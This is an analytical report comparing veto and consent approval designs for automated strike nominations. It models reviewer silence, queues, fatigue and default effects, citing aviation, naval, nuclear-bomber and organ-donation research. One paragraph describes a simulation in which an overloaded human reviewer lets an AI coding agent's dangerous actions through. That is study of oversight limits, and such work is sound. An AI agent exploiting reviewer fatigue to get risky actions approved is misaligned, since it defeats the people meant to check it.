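# Approve-unless-vetoed and wait-for-approval designs in automated workflows, and their effect on strike decisions

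## The two designs and the terms used for them

In many automated workflows, software proposes an action and a person can accept or refuse it before it happens. Hospitals and airliners have such workflows, and armed forces use them in choosing what to strike. Their designers must decide what happens when the person does not answer. In a veto design, the action goes ahead unless a human objects in time, while in a consent design it waits until a human explicitly approves it.

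Suppose that software analysing drone video marks a truck beside a warehouse as a rocket launcher and proposes a strike on it. Such a proposal, whether from a person or a machine, is a nomination, and the officer who can approve or stop it is the reviewer. The reviewer's screen shows the image, the location and a sixty-second countdown. Under either design, the strike happens if the reviewer presses "yes" and does not happen if the reviewer presses "no". The designs can be identical except in what happens when the reviewer presses nothing, for example because a different nomination has taken up the whole minute. The strike then goes ahead under the veto design but not under the consent design.

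If the truck carried vegetables, the reviewer's silence leads to a wrong strike under the veto design, meaning a strike on something that should not have been attacked. If it was a launcher, the same silence leads to a missed strike under the consent design, meaning a valid target that was nominated but not struck. Each design therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, by amounts that depend on how often reviewers stay silent and on which nominations.

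### The parts of an approval step

The step begins with a proposal, which may concern one truck or a batch of forty buildings. The reviewer may see only a label and a map position, or may also see the video, the software's confidence and any evidence against the proposal. During the review window, the reviewer can answer yes, answer no or not respond. The default action is what happens if the reviewer does not respond. The review window is the time between the proposal and the moment the default takes effect. In a veto design, the window ends at launch. In a consent design, it may have no fixed end and closes when the proposal lapses, for instance because the truck has left.

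Silence here means any lack of an answer. The reviewer may agree and see no need to say so, may have doubts and want another minute, or may be on the telephone. The radio link may also have dropped, so that the question never arrived. The workflow receives no input in any of these cases, so it treats them alike. A designer who reads silence as agreement is guessing that agreement is the most common reason for it.

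### Levels of automation

Researchers usually place the two designs on a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a study of drone supervision, reproduces the scale. In brief, the levels are as follows.

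| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
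| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

Level 5 is the consent design. The computer selects one action and performs it only if the human approves. At level 4 the computer also suggests a single action, but the human has to carry it out. Approving an action at level 5 takes only one keystroke, even if the human has given it little thought.

Level 6 is the veto design. The computer announces one action and performs it unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. The scale sets no minimum for that time, so level 6 becomes more like level 7 as the time gets shorter. A reviewer with two seconds to study a photograph of a truck formally has a veto but in practice learns of the strike afterwards.

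The effect of moving from level 5 to level 6 depends on how many proposals the reviewer answers in time, which the numbering does not show. If a reviewer answers every proposal on time, and answers it the same way under both rules, the two levels produce the same strikes. If a reviewer answers only half, the other half goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. The scale also leaves open how the human should decide when to step in, an objection Dekker and Woods (1999) raised in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. It describes who may act and when, but designers cannot use it to predict how well anyone will do so.

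### "Consent" and "exception"

Researchers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Mitchell and colleagues match the names to the levels this way, and Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, use the same names for the two operating modes of the Patriot air-defence missile system.

The terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" come from work on cockpit automation. Billings (1991), in the NASA memorandum *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, placed both on a range from direct manual control to fully autonomous flight. Under management by consent, the automation works toward the goals the pilots set but needs their agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising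 altitude until a pilot enabled it. Billings knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the flight requires and does so unless the pilot objects.

Billings thought that requiring consent keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do and gives them a natural moment to stop it. He thought consent might matter more once "smart" decision-making systems arrived, since those would need a long period of close watching. He saw its weakness too, and asked for research into how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory". His arguments were about good design for airliners, and are not evidence of how many errors either arrangement would produce in a cockpit, let alone in targeting.

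Billings's version of management by exception is also looser than level 6. A flight management system flies its programmed route without announcing each turn or waiting some seconds for an objection, and the pilot can change its instructions at any time. The boundary with management by consent could also blur. Billings remarked that one might call even yaw damping, an automatic correction that runs continuously, management by consent, because pilots of older aircraft could switch it off. By the definitions used for strike decisions, that would be closer to a veto, since the correction runs until somebody stops it.

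An older meaning of "exception" adds to the confusion. Dekker and Woods trace the phrase to writers on factory management, including Towne in 1886 and Taylor in 1911. Taylor wanted an assistant to read the reports first and point out everything unusually good or bad, so that the manager could ignore the rest. In this older sense, an exception is an abnormal case that somebody passes upward. In a veto design, the exception is the reviewer's own objection, and the reviewer receives every nomination, including the routine ones. Dekker and Woods's experiment on air traffic control belongs to the older tradition. Controllers let aircraft manage their own separation and had to judge when a situation was going badly enough to take over. Findings from such work are relevant to the difficulty of intervening in time, but much less relevant to what happens when a person fails to answer a specific question.

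### In the loop, on the loop, and forced choice

Military writers more often speak of a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop". Roughly, a human in the loop has to act before the system can proceed, while a human on the loop watches and may step in. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, illustrates both with the Aegis combat system on Australian destroyers. Someone programs in advance which threats the system should fire on, or recommend firing on. The system can then respond as programmed unless a person intervenes, or it can require a person to act at certain decision points before it launches a missile.

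The term "on the loop" covers two different jobs. In one, the system announces each target and allows the operator, say, twenty seconds to veto it. In the other, the system announces nothing, and the operator watches the general picture with a button that halts everything. This second operator has to notice, unprompted, that one engagement among many is going wrong, and may have to shut down the ship's defence to prevent it. In this report, "veto design" means only the timed veto on each action, though the US Defense Department's official category of "operator-supervised" weapons includes both. "In the loop" is also vague, since the human action it requires might be a decision on each target or one signature in the morning on a list of fifty.

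Neither phrase covers a forced choice, a design with no default in which the workflow cannot continue until the human answers yes or no. As in a consent design, nothing happens without a yes. But a consent design lets the reviewer deal with other nominations while an unanswered one moves down the queue and lapses, whereas a forced choice requires an answer before the reviewer can move on. This puts a definite answer on record for each nomination, but a slow answer holds up the rest. In targeting, a forced choice is also not fully neutral, because no strike happens while the question is unanswered, and a target such as a truck can keep moving. A long enough silence therefore leads to the same missed strike as in a consent design.

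Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, so relying heavily on a system that is nearly always right need not be a bias. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a decision maker with this bias either does not look for information that contradicts the computer's solution or disregards it.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with the default effect, which is the change in people's choices caused by changing what happens if nobody chooses. An experimenter could separate them in the truck example by keeping the default fixed and telling some reviewers that software made the nomination and others that an equally reliable human analyst did. More approvals in the software group would point to automation bias. The experimenter could then tell all reviewers that the nomination came from software and change only what happens if they don't respond.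 Any resulting difference would be a default effect. Both effects favour the strike in a veto design, but they oppose each other in a consent design, because trust in the software favours approval and inertia favours leaving the request unanswered.

### Both rules before software

Either rule can be used without a computer. Dekker and Woods print the ten levels with "subordinate" instead of the "computer" found in other versions, and the list works just as well.

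American nuclear bombers operated under a consent rule in the late 1950s. The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services) describes a procedure called "Fail Safe". In an emergency, crews were to take off at once, fly to a given point on the way to their targets, and turn for home there unless they had received the "go" word. The Chief of Staff was worried about false alarms because he expected future warning radars to pick up false targets. Unlike a missile, a bomber launched in error could come back, so he made the launch automatic and required an explicit order only for the attack, which could not be undone.

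In tests the go word reached 95% of the aircraft. The other 5% would have turned back from an attack their commanders had ordered, resulting in missed strikes. If crews had instead been told to attack unless they heard a recall, a radio link of the same quality would have let 5% of the force fly on to its targets after a false alarm. The failure rate is the same under both rules, but the default determines which error results. This is about the most direct evidence available on strikes, though it covers only whether a radio message gets through, not how commanders would have judged the alarm.

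The Air Force called the arrangement "positive control", and made a film in 1963 and 1964 to reassure the public about it after *Dr. Strangelove* and similar stories. Burr (2010), presenting the film for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, points out that it omitted the crews' having some capacity to use their weapons without authority. Burr cites a former Air Force pilot, Don Clawson, who recalled that no electronic interlock on the B-52 stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. The consent rule was part of the crews' orders. Software can enforce such a rule more firmly by withholding the launch command until the approval arrives.

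Navies developed the opposite practice. According to CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, the Cold War fleet divided its missions by environment, such as air, surface and subsurface, and delegated each to a warfare commander so that the force could react quickly. The accompanying rule is called "command by negation", or "command by veto" in Australian usage. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* dates it to the Second World War and the 1950s, when radar, aircraft and guided weapons made it impossible for one captain to stay informed and available around the clock. A subordinate announces an intention in the commander's presence or over a communication circuit, and may assume approval unless the commander countermands it. The US joint doctrine that the article quotes goes a little further by requiring a subordinate who has been delegated a function to act "without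 delay" and keep the superior informed. This doesn't guarantee the superior any time to review an action before it is taken, which puts the practice somewhere between levels 6 and 7.

The naval precedent lends less support to a veto design for software than it may seem to. The subordinate is a trained officer who works from pre-planned responses and shares the commander's understanding of the situation, so even when the commander stays silent, a second person has judged the shot. The article also describes the rule as one for defensive and procedural actions, where a few seconds can decide whether the ship survives, and says offensive actions are seldom as urgent. The commander alone holds authority to use the ship's strike weapons and never passes it to a warfare officer. For a Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at a land target, a higher headquarters develops and approves the mission before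 the ship fires.

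## What changes when the reviewer does not answer

If the reviewer judges nominations the same way under both designs, the results differ only for nominations the reviewer does not answer. A model with three probabilities shows how large that difference is and what it depends on. Its inputs are illustrative and do not come from any armed force or experiment, so the model shows how the quantities relate but does not estimate how many wrong strikes to expect in a real campaign.

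### The model

Let r be the chance that the reviewer reaches a judgement before the review window closes. For a reviewer who has reached a judgement, let d be the chance of objecting to an invalid target and f the chance of objecting to a valid one. A perfect reviewer would have r = 1, d = 1 and f = 0.

Take an invalid target, such as the vegetable truck. Under the consent design, a strike happens only if the reviewer reaches a judgement and then fails to object, which has probability r(1 − d). Under the veto design, only a timely objection prevents the strike. That has probability rd, so the strike goes ahead with probability 1 − rd. The difference is

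(1 − rd) − r(1 − d) = 1 − r.

For a valid target, f replaces d, so the probabilities become r(1 − f) and 1 − rf. Their difference is again 1 − r.

With judgement held fixed, switching from consent to veto adds 1 − r to the chance of a strike on each target, valid or invalid, regardless of d and f. A more discerning reviewer reduces wrong strikes under both designs but does not narrow the gap between them. The gap closes only when every nomination gets a judgement (r = 1). When r = 0, the veto design carries out every nomination and the consent design carries out none.

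### One hundred nominations

Suppose software makes 100 nominations, 10 of them invalid, with r = 0.8, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05. On average, the reviewer's answers are as follows.

| | Judged, no objection | Judged, objection | No judgement in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 valid targets | 68.4 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 10 invalid targets | 3.2 | 4.8 | 2 |

The consent design strikes only the targets in the first column, which gives 68.4 valid strikes and 3.2 wrong ones. The veto design also strikes the targets in the last column, which raises the totals to 86.4 valid strikes and 5.2 wrong ones. Missed strikes fall from 21.6 to 3.6.

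The veto design therefore produces 18 more valid strikes and 2 more wrong ones. It is the better default only if one wrong strike does less harm than nine valid strikes do good. This break-even ratio is the ratio of valid to invalid nominations, here 90 to 10. It would be 3 if a quarter of the nominations were invalid and 19 if one in twenty were. The reviewer's response rate, r, changes the size of the difference between the two designs but not the break-even ratio, because 1 − r multiplies both the gain and the loss.

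Weighing errors by their probability and severity is standard in research on automation. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses this method to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the value, positive or negative, of each outcome, and how common failures are. The paper also discusses criteria other than expected value, which matter for strikes because an expected-value rule allows enough valid strikes to make up for any number of wrong ones. A commander who will accept no more than four wrong strikes per hundred nominations would reject the veto design in this example, however valuable the other 18 targets were.

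The break-even ratio of nine also depends on missed strikes being lost for good. If half the missed targets reappear and are struck later, the veto design gains about nine valid strikes rather than 18, while the harm from wrong strikes stays the same, so the ratio falls to about 4.5.

Getting more answers from the reviewer reduces wrong strikes under the veto design but increases them under the consent design, because the reviewer approves some invalid nominations that would otherwise have lapsed. If the reviewer always answers (r = 1) and the other inputs are unchanged, both designs produce 85.5 valid strikes and 4 wrong ones. At the earlier value of r, the consent design produced 3.2 wrong ones. A forced choice would give the same result as r = 1 if every target stayed put until the reviewer answered.

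### Silence on the hard cases

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is equally likely not to answer whether the target is valid or invalid, as would be the case if a radio link dropped at random. But a reviewer may also not answer because the picture is confusing, which is more likely with a truck that only resembles a launcher than with a launcher in plain view.

Suppose the reviewer judges half of the invalid targets and 83.3% of the valid ones in time. The reviewer still judges 80 of every hundred nominations, but the 20 unanswered ones now consist of 15 valid targets and 5 invalid ones. The break-even ratio drops from nine to three.

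In general, the ratio is the number of valid targets divided by the number of invalid ones among the unanswered nominations. The software's overall error rate can mislead in either direction as a guide to this ratio. For example, a reviewer who opens the doubtful-looking nominations first will leave mostly sound ones unanswered, so the overall rate will overstate the errors among them. Finding the ratio for a real workflow would require investigating what the targets were in a sample of the unanswered nominations.

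The model also assumed that the default does not affect the reviewer's judgement, which research on defaults gives reason to doubt. If a reviewer under the veto design takes the coming strike as a sign that others have already checked the target, d might fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Wrong strikes would then rise to 6.8. A consent design could also lower d if approving becomes a habit. The table shows how each change affects the hundred nominations.

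| Assumption | Consent: valid and wrong strikes | Veto: valid and wrong strikes | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 68.4 and 3.2 | 86.4 and 5.2 | 9 |
| Silence falls on hard cases | 71.3 and 2.0 | 86.3 and 7.0 | 3 |
| Veto design lowers d to 0.4 | 68.4 and 3.2 | 86.4 and 6.8 | 5 |
| Both of these changes | 71.3 and 2.0 | 86.3 and 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Consent design lowers d to 0.4 | 68.4 and 4.8 | 86.4 and 5.2 | 45 |

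The break-even ratio ranges from 2.5 to 45, although the software and its error rate are the same in every row. Knowing the nominations' accuracy is therefore not enough to choose a default. The choice also depends on which nominations go unanswered and how each design affects the reviewer's judgement.

### How time and queues produce silence

The value of r depends on how long judgements take, how long the window is and how many nominations compete for the reviewer. Suppose judgement times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds, so short judgements are the most common and a few take very long. The chance of finishing within t seconds is then 1 − e^(−t/20). For a single nomination with a 30-second window, r is 0.78.

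*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) treats people as able to solve only one complex problem at a time, so simultaneous problems form a queue. If four nominations arrive at once, each with its own 30-second window, and the reviewer takes them in turn, the chances of a judgement in time are 78% for the first, 44% for the second, 19% for the third and 7% for the fourth. On average the reviewer judges about 1.5 of the four in time, and r falls to 0.37.

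If the original hundred nominations arrived in 25 such batches, the consent design would produce 31.5 valid strikes and 1.5 wrong ones, while the veto design would produce 88.3 valid strikes and 7.8 wrong ones. The reviewer tells trucks from launchers as well as before, but now never judges 63 of the 100 nominations.

Nominations may also arrive in a steady, irregular stream. Military analysts have long studied queues of this sort, in which the "customers" leave if nobody attends to them. Barrer (1957), in *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service*, wrote about them while at the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group in Washington. Bocquet (2005), in *Queueing Theory with Reneging*, collected the formulas for Australia's defence research organisation, with the identification of radar and sonar contacts as one application. Let ρ be the load on the reviewer, meaning the average judgement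 time divided by the average gap between nominations. For one reviewer, random arrivals and exponential judgement times, the share of nominations that time out is

(1 − ρ)E / (1 − ρE), where E = e^((ρ − 1) × window ÷ average judgement time).

At ρ = 1 the formula is taken as a limit. The first two columns of percentages below use it for judgements averaging 20 seconds. The last column uses a related formula for a case Barrer had already distinguished, in which a customer cannot be lost after reaching the server. In a review system, this would mean that the countdown stops when the reviewer opens the nomination.

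| Average gap between nominations | Judged, 30-second window | Judged, 60-second window | Judged, 30-second window that stops on opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 69% | 87% | 87% |
| 20 seconds | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| 10 seconds | 44% | 49% | 47% |

Doubling the window helps a lot when nominations are sparse but hardly at all when they are frequent. If a nomination arrives every ten seconds and each takes twenty seconds to judge, the reviewer can judge at most half of them, however long the window is. Fixing this requires fewer nominations or more reviewers.

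These percentages depend on the assumed spread of judgement times. Bocquet notes that the results are quite sensitive to this spread when a customer can be lost during service. If every judgement took exactly 20 seconds, the reviewer would always finish a single nomination within a 30-second window, but would judge only one of four that arrived together. Estimates for a real workflow therefore need the measured distribution of judgement times, not just the average.

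A reviewer can also waste time on nominations that no longer matter. In *Servicing Impatient Tasks That Have Uncertain Outcomes*, Gaver and Jacobs (1999) modelled military and medical queues whose tasks have deadlines and may be misidentified. They listed friendly fire and injury to non-combatants among the possible results of "service". In their basic version, nobody can tell which tasks have expired, so the server works through them all. Removing the expired tasks would improve the chances of the rest. In a wait-for-approval queue with no time limit, a reviewer might likewise spend twenty seconds on a truck that left ten minutes ago.

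### Hurry and fatigue

A reviewer who sees a queue building up may speed up, which raises r but probably lowers d. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, 2010) studies this trade-off for a person making yes-or-no decisions. The chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve as the person spends more time on the task, while the tasks still waiting lose value.

The trade-off differs between the two designs. If the reviewer in the batches-of-four example cuts the average judgement from 20 seconds to 10, d halves to 0.3 and the reviewer judges about 2.7 nominations in each batch. Under the veto design, wrong strikes per hundred nominations barely change, going from 7.8 to 8.0, because the effects of more judgements and poorer judgements nearly cancel out. Under the consent design, they roughly triple, from 1.5 to 4.7, because a hurried approval releases a strike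 that would have been blocked if the reviewer had not answered. Valid strikes under consent also rise by about 26. The low number of wrong strikes under consent in a busy period therefore came partly from nominations lapsing, and urging the reviewer to clear the queue reduces that protection.

Long hours of review may lower d even without a queue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a guard program that lets some of an AI coding agent's actions run and sends others to a person for approval. The simulated person catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions to the person let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan notes that this pattern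 follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. If the assumption holds, changing the default would offer no protection, because a tired reviewer who approves everything causes the same wrong strikes under either rule.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queue with a nomination every ten seconds and a 30-second window, the reviewer would be busy about 87% of the time, so assuming that d stayed at 0.6 there would be optimistic.

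Organisations could measure these quantities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, the time reviewers spend on each request and how many approvals they give per hour. It also recommends using test cases with known answers, and comparing what reviewers catch under a normal load with what an unhurried evaluation finds. For nominations, the queue records would help to estimate r, and the test cases would help to estimate d.

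### How many actions each design requires

In the original example, the consent design requires 71.6 approvals, 68.4 for valid targets and 3.2 for invalid ones. The reviewer can let rejected nominations lapse. The veto design requires only 8.4 vetoes, 4.8 for invalid targets and 3.6 for valid ones. The consent design therefore requires more than eight times as many actions from the reviewer.

The saving in effort is usually much smaller than that, because the reviewer has to examine a nomination before deciding not to veto it. Eighty judgements of twenty seconds each take nearly 27 minutes under either design. If pressing a button takes two seconds, the veto design saves about two minutes. If each approval instead takes ten seconds, because the reviewer has to enter a code and fill in a form, and a veto still takes two, it saves nearly twelve minutes, some of which could go into judging more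 nominations. The veto design saves much work only when approving is laborious or when the reviewer stops examining most nominations. In the second case r or d has fallen, which leads to more wrong strikes.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a simulation that Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki ran to compare levels 5, 6 and 7 of the automation scale during an emergency in a nuclear power plant. The task included closing a valve to stop coolant flowing through a pipe. Level 6, the veto design, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator, gave the lowest mental workload. The workload result fits the arithmetic above, since a person with a veto still has to watch. However, the simulation concerned a fixed procedure, and its time and workload results don't show how many wrong actions each level would cause.

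A veto design also makes r harder to observe. In the example, the reviewer gives no input on 91.6 of the 100 nominations. The reviewer looked at 71.6 of these and had no objection, while nobody reached a judgement on the other 20, but the system's log would be the same for both groups. A consent design separates approved nominations from unanswered ones, although the log cannot record how much thought went into an approval.

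### Models of authority under time pressure

Several researchers have used mathematical models to study when a machine should act without waiting for a person. The closest parallel to the model above is in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012). In its example, a car ahead brakes hard, and the computer in the car behind detects that its driver is not braking. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's failure to act, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response. If the computer recognises both conditions 90% of the time and drivers respond to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent 72% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 90%. (These percentages are also illustrative.) The driver's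 chance of responding corresponds to r.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take over is indispensable for avoiding such accidents. When the computer detects a danger that is not there, it intervenes equally often whether it is designed to warn or to brake, but a false warning is annoying, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. They acknowledge this but do not weigh these harms in their equations, so the equations alone cannot show that automatic braking is better overall. For strikes, the difference in harm could decide which design is better, because a false warning corresponds to a mistaken nomination and needless braking to a wrong strike. Automatic braking also gives the driver no announced period for a veto, so it is closer to level 7 than to level 6.

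Inagaki's earlier work on aborted takeoffs does include the losses from wrong or late decisions. If an engine fails as an airliner accelerates, the pilots should normally stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise continue. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, decide and begin to act. In Inagaki's model, the alert can be false, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the losses vary with the circumstances. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) contrast this model with Sheridan and Parasuraman's analysis, which covered the accuracy of decisions but not their speed.

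Inagaki proved that the decision whether to abort a takeoff should sometimes belong to the pilot and sometimes to the computer. The pilot should decide well below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the situation. An aircraft on a runway keeps accelerating while the pilot hesitates, so delay soon removes the option of stopping safely. A missile closing on a ship creates similar pressure, but a truck parked beside a warehouse usually does not, so the argument for handing the decision to the machine is much weaker for such targets.

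*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) models the wait for a user's decision. A research group at the University of Southern California encountered drawbacks of both defaults when it used software assistants to arrange meetings. At first, an assistant that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely, leaving colleagues in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then had the assistants act on their own after five minutes without a reply, and one wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out.

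In their analysis, the machine should take the decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the loss from delay does not accelerate, the machine should wait indefinitely. The condition also shows why a single time limit can fail. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations but an hour on a handheld device. If response times are exponentially distributed, a five-minute limit would catch 63% of replies from workstations but only 8% from handheld devices.

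Scerri and colleagues also let the machine allow more time for a reply, for example by postponing a meeting for fifteen minutes, which inconvenienced everyone else. The equivalent for a nomination would be keeping a drone over the truck and extending the review window. In their model, a postponement helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. An extension does little good if the radio link is down or if the reviewer was about to answer anyway.

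## Why people leave a default in place, and what organ donation shows

Queues and short review windows can leave a reviewer with no time to answer. But people also leave defaults in place when they have plenty of time, even in decisions as important as saving for retirement. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and the remedy depends on which one applies. An easier form should help if people keep a default because changing it is a nuisance, but it will make little difference if they keep it because they take it as advice.

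### Five possible causes

Changing a default takes physical effort, such as filling in a form or finding a stamp, and the mental effort of working out what one wants. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein removed most of the physical effort in an online experiment on organ donation, which they published in 2003 and discussed again in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004). Participants could change their answer with one mouse click, and the default still made a difference of 40 percentage points. So a default effect can occur with hardly any physical effort, though effort may add to it. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) put the average effect of making an option inconvenient at 0.67 standard deviations, but that estimate comes from only five results and has a confidence interval of 0.14 to 1.19.

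People may also read the default as a recommendation. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) tested this for organ donation and retirement saving, and found that a policy-maker's choice of default can reveal what they favour and that people take the default as the recommended course. If so, a default should have less effect when people distrust whoever set it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found this, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

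A third possibility is that people count gains and losses from the default. Losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, so giving up the default looks worse than never having had it. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted their home with either cheap incandescent light bulbs or more expensive, efficient ones, and would swap them without charging for labour. When the incandescent bulbs were already installed, 44% of participants chose them, compared with 20% when the efficient bulbs were installed. When writing down their thoughts, participants tended to list more advantages of the installed bulbs, and to list them earlier. Their ratings of how far they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes did not predict whether they kept the default. This is weak evidence against the view that people keep a default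 because they take it as a recommendation, since people may not know why they chose as they did.

In a later experiment, the researchers had some participants list reasons for the installed bulbs first and others list reasons for the alternative first. Among those who started with the installed bulbs, efficient bulbs were 39 percentage points more popular as the default than as the alternative. Among those who started with the alternative, the difference was 7 percentage points and not statistically significant. Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminates the default effect.

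Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In both comparisons, the default changed together with the type of bulb participants had to think about first, so the 39 points combine the effects of both changes. With the order of thoughts held fixed, the default still shifted choices by an average of 16 or 23 points, depending on the direction of the 7-point difference. Thinking about the alternative first can therefore offset a default, but the default seems to work in other ways too. All of these figures are rough because the experiment had only 126 participants.

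Some people keep a default because they never notice the question or never get round to answering it. This inattention is hard to study in an experiment, because the participants are already looking at the question. Dinner and colleagues also excluded the fastest 5% of participants, who probably included some of the least attentive. Varying the time available comes closer to isolating attention. White and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Limits of Defaults*, which combines four experiments with four pilot experiments. Making the desired action the default gave it a larger advantage when people had little time, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer.

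The last proposed cause is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by omission less severely than equal harm by action. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills children and a vaccine that prevents it but occasionally kills a child. Many would not accept the vaccine even if it was clearly less dangerous than the disease. Since doing nothing usually leaves things as they are, these people could simply have preferred the status quo. In *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron separated the two explanations by describing situations that would change unless somebody acted. People still reacted more strongly to bad results when they came from acting than from doing nothing. A veto design creates this kind of situation, because the strike happens unless the reviewer acts.

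### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the increase averaged 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, two showed one in the opposite direction, and ten showed no significant effect.

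To find out why defaults work, two trained raters judged how likely each study's design was to trigger particular causes. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the existing state of affairs. How easy the default was to change made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the studies rarely varied it systematically. Governments sometimes vary the ease of opting out a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

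A larger meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues (2022) covered "nudges" in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Across 447 effects from 212 publications, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. It was 0.58 for changes to the structure of a decision, the group that includes defaults.

These averages will be too high if researchers and journals tend to publish successes and leave out failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for this, and the overall average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study that had several, the corrected average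 for this group was 0.23. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used a different correction and reached a similar overall conclusion in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes what these corrected averages mean. Both corrections assume that the true effects of different nudges are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the corrections must also assume that a large number of negative results went unpublished. Another possibility is that most nudges do a little and a few do a lot. Which account is right can't be determined from the published data alone. The correction models also imply that effects differ widely between nudges, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to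 0.5, so some nudges could have large effects even if the average is near zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless.

Complete trial records avoid the problem of unpublished results. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises work by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained the records of two organisations that run nudge trials for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges increased take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

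The dispute concerns nudges of every kind, and defaults may work better than most. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies, and the result suggested that the missing ones had found large effects, which raised their estimate to 0.80. But they advise caution because such checks can mislead when results vary this much. It seems safe to conclude that defaults often matter, but that no pooled average can predict how much one will matter in a particular workflow. The 27-point figure is an especially poor guide to strikes because most of the studies asked people what they wanted to buy, save or donate, whereas a strike reviewer has to judge a fact, such as whether a truck is a rocket launcher.

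### Consent and donors in different countries

Organ donation laws use the same two designs. Someone who has registered no decision is not a donor under an opt-in law, which works like a consent design, but is presumed to agree under an opt-out law, which works like a veto design. Researchers can also follow what happens after the default takes effect, which they cannot do in most laboratory studies of defaults.

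In their online experiment, Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents were not donors unless they chose to be, and 42% agreed to donate. A second group learned that residents were donors unless they objected, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose, with no default, and 79% agreed to donate. The difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant. Most participants were apparently willing to donate when they had to answer, so the opt-in rate understated their willingness. The question was hypothetical, though, and each group had only about 54 people.

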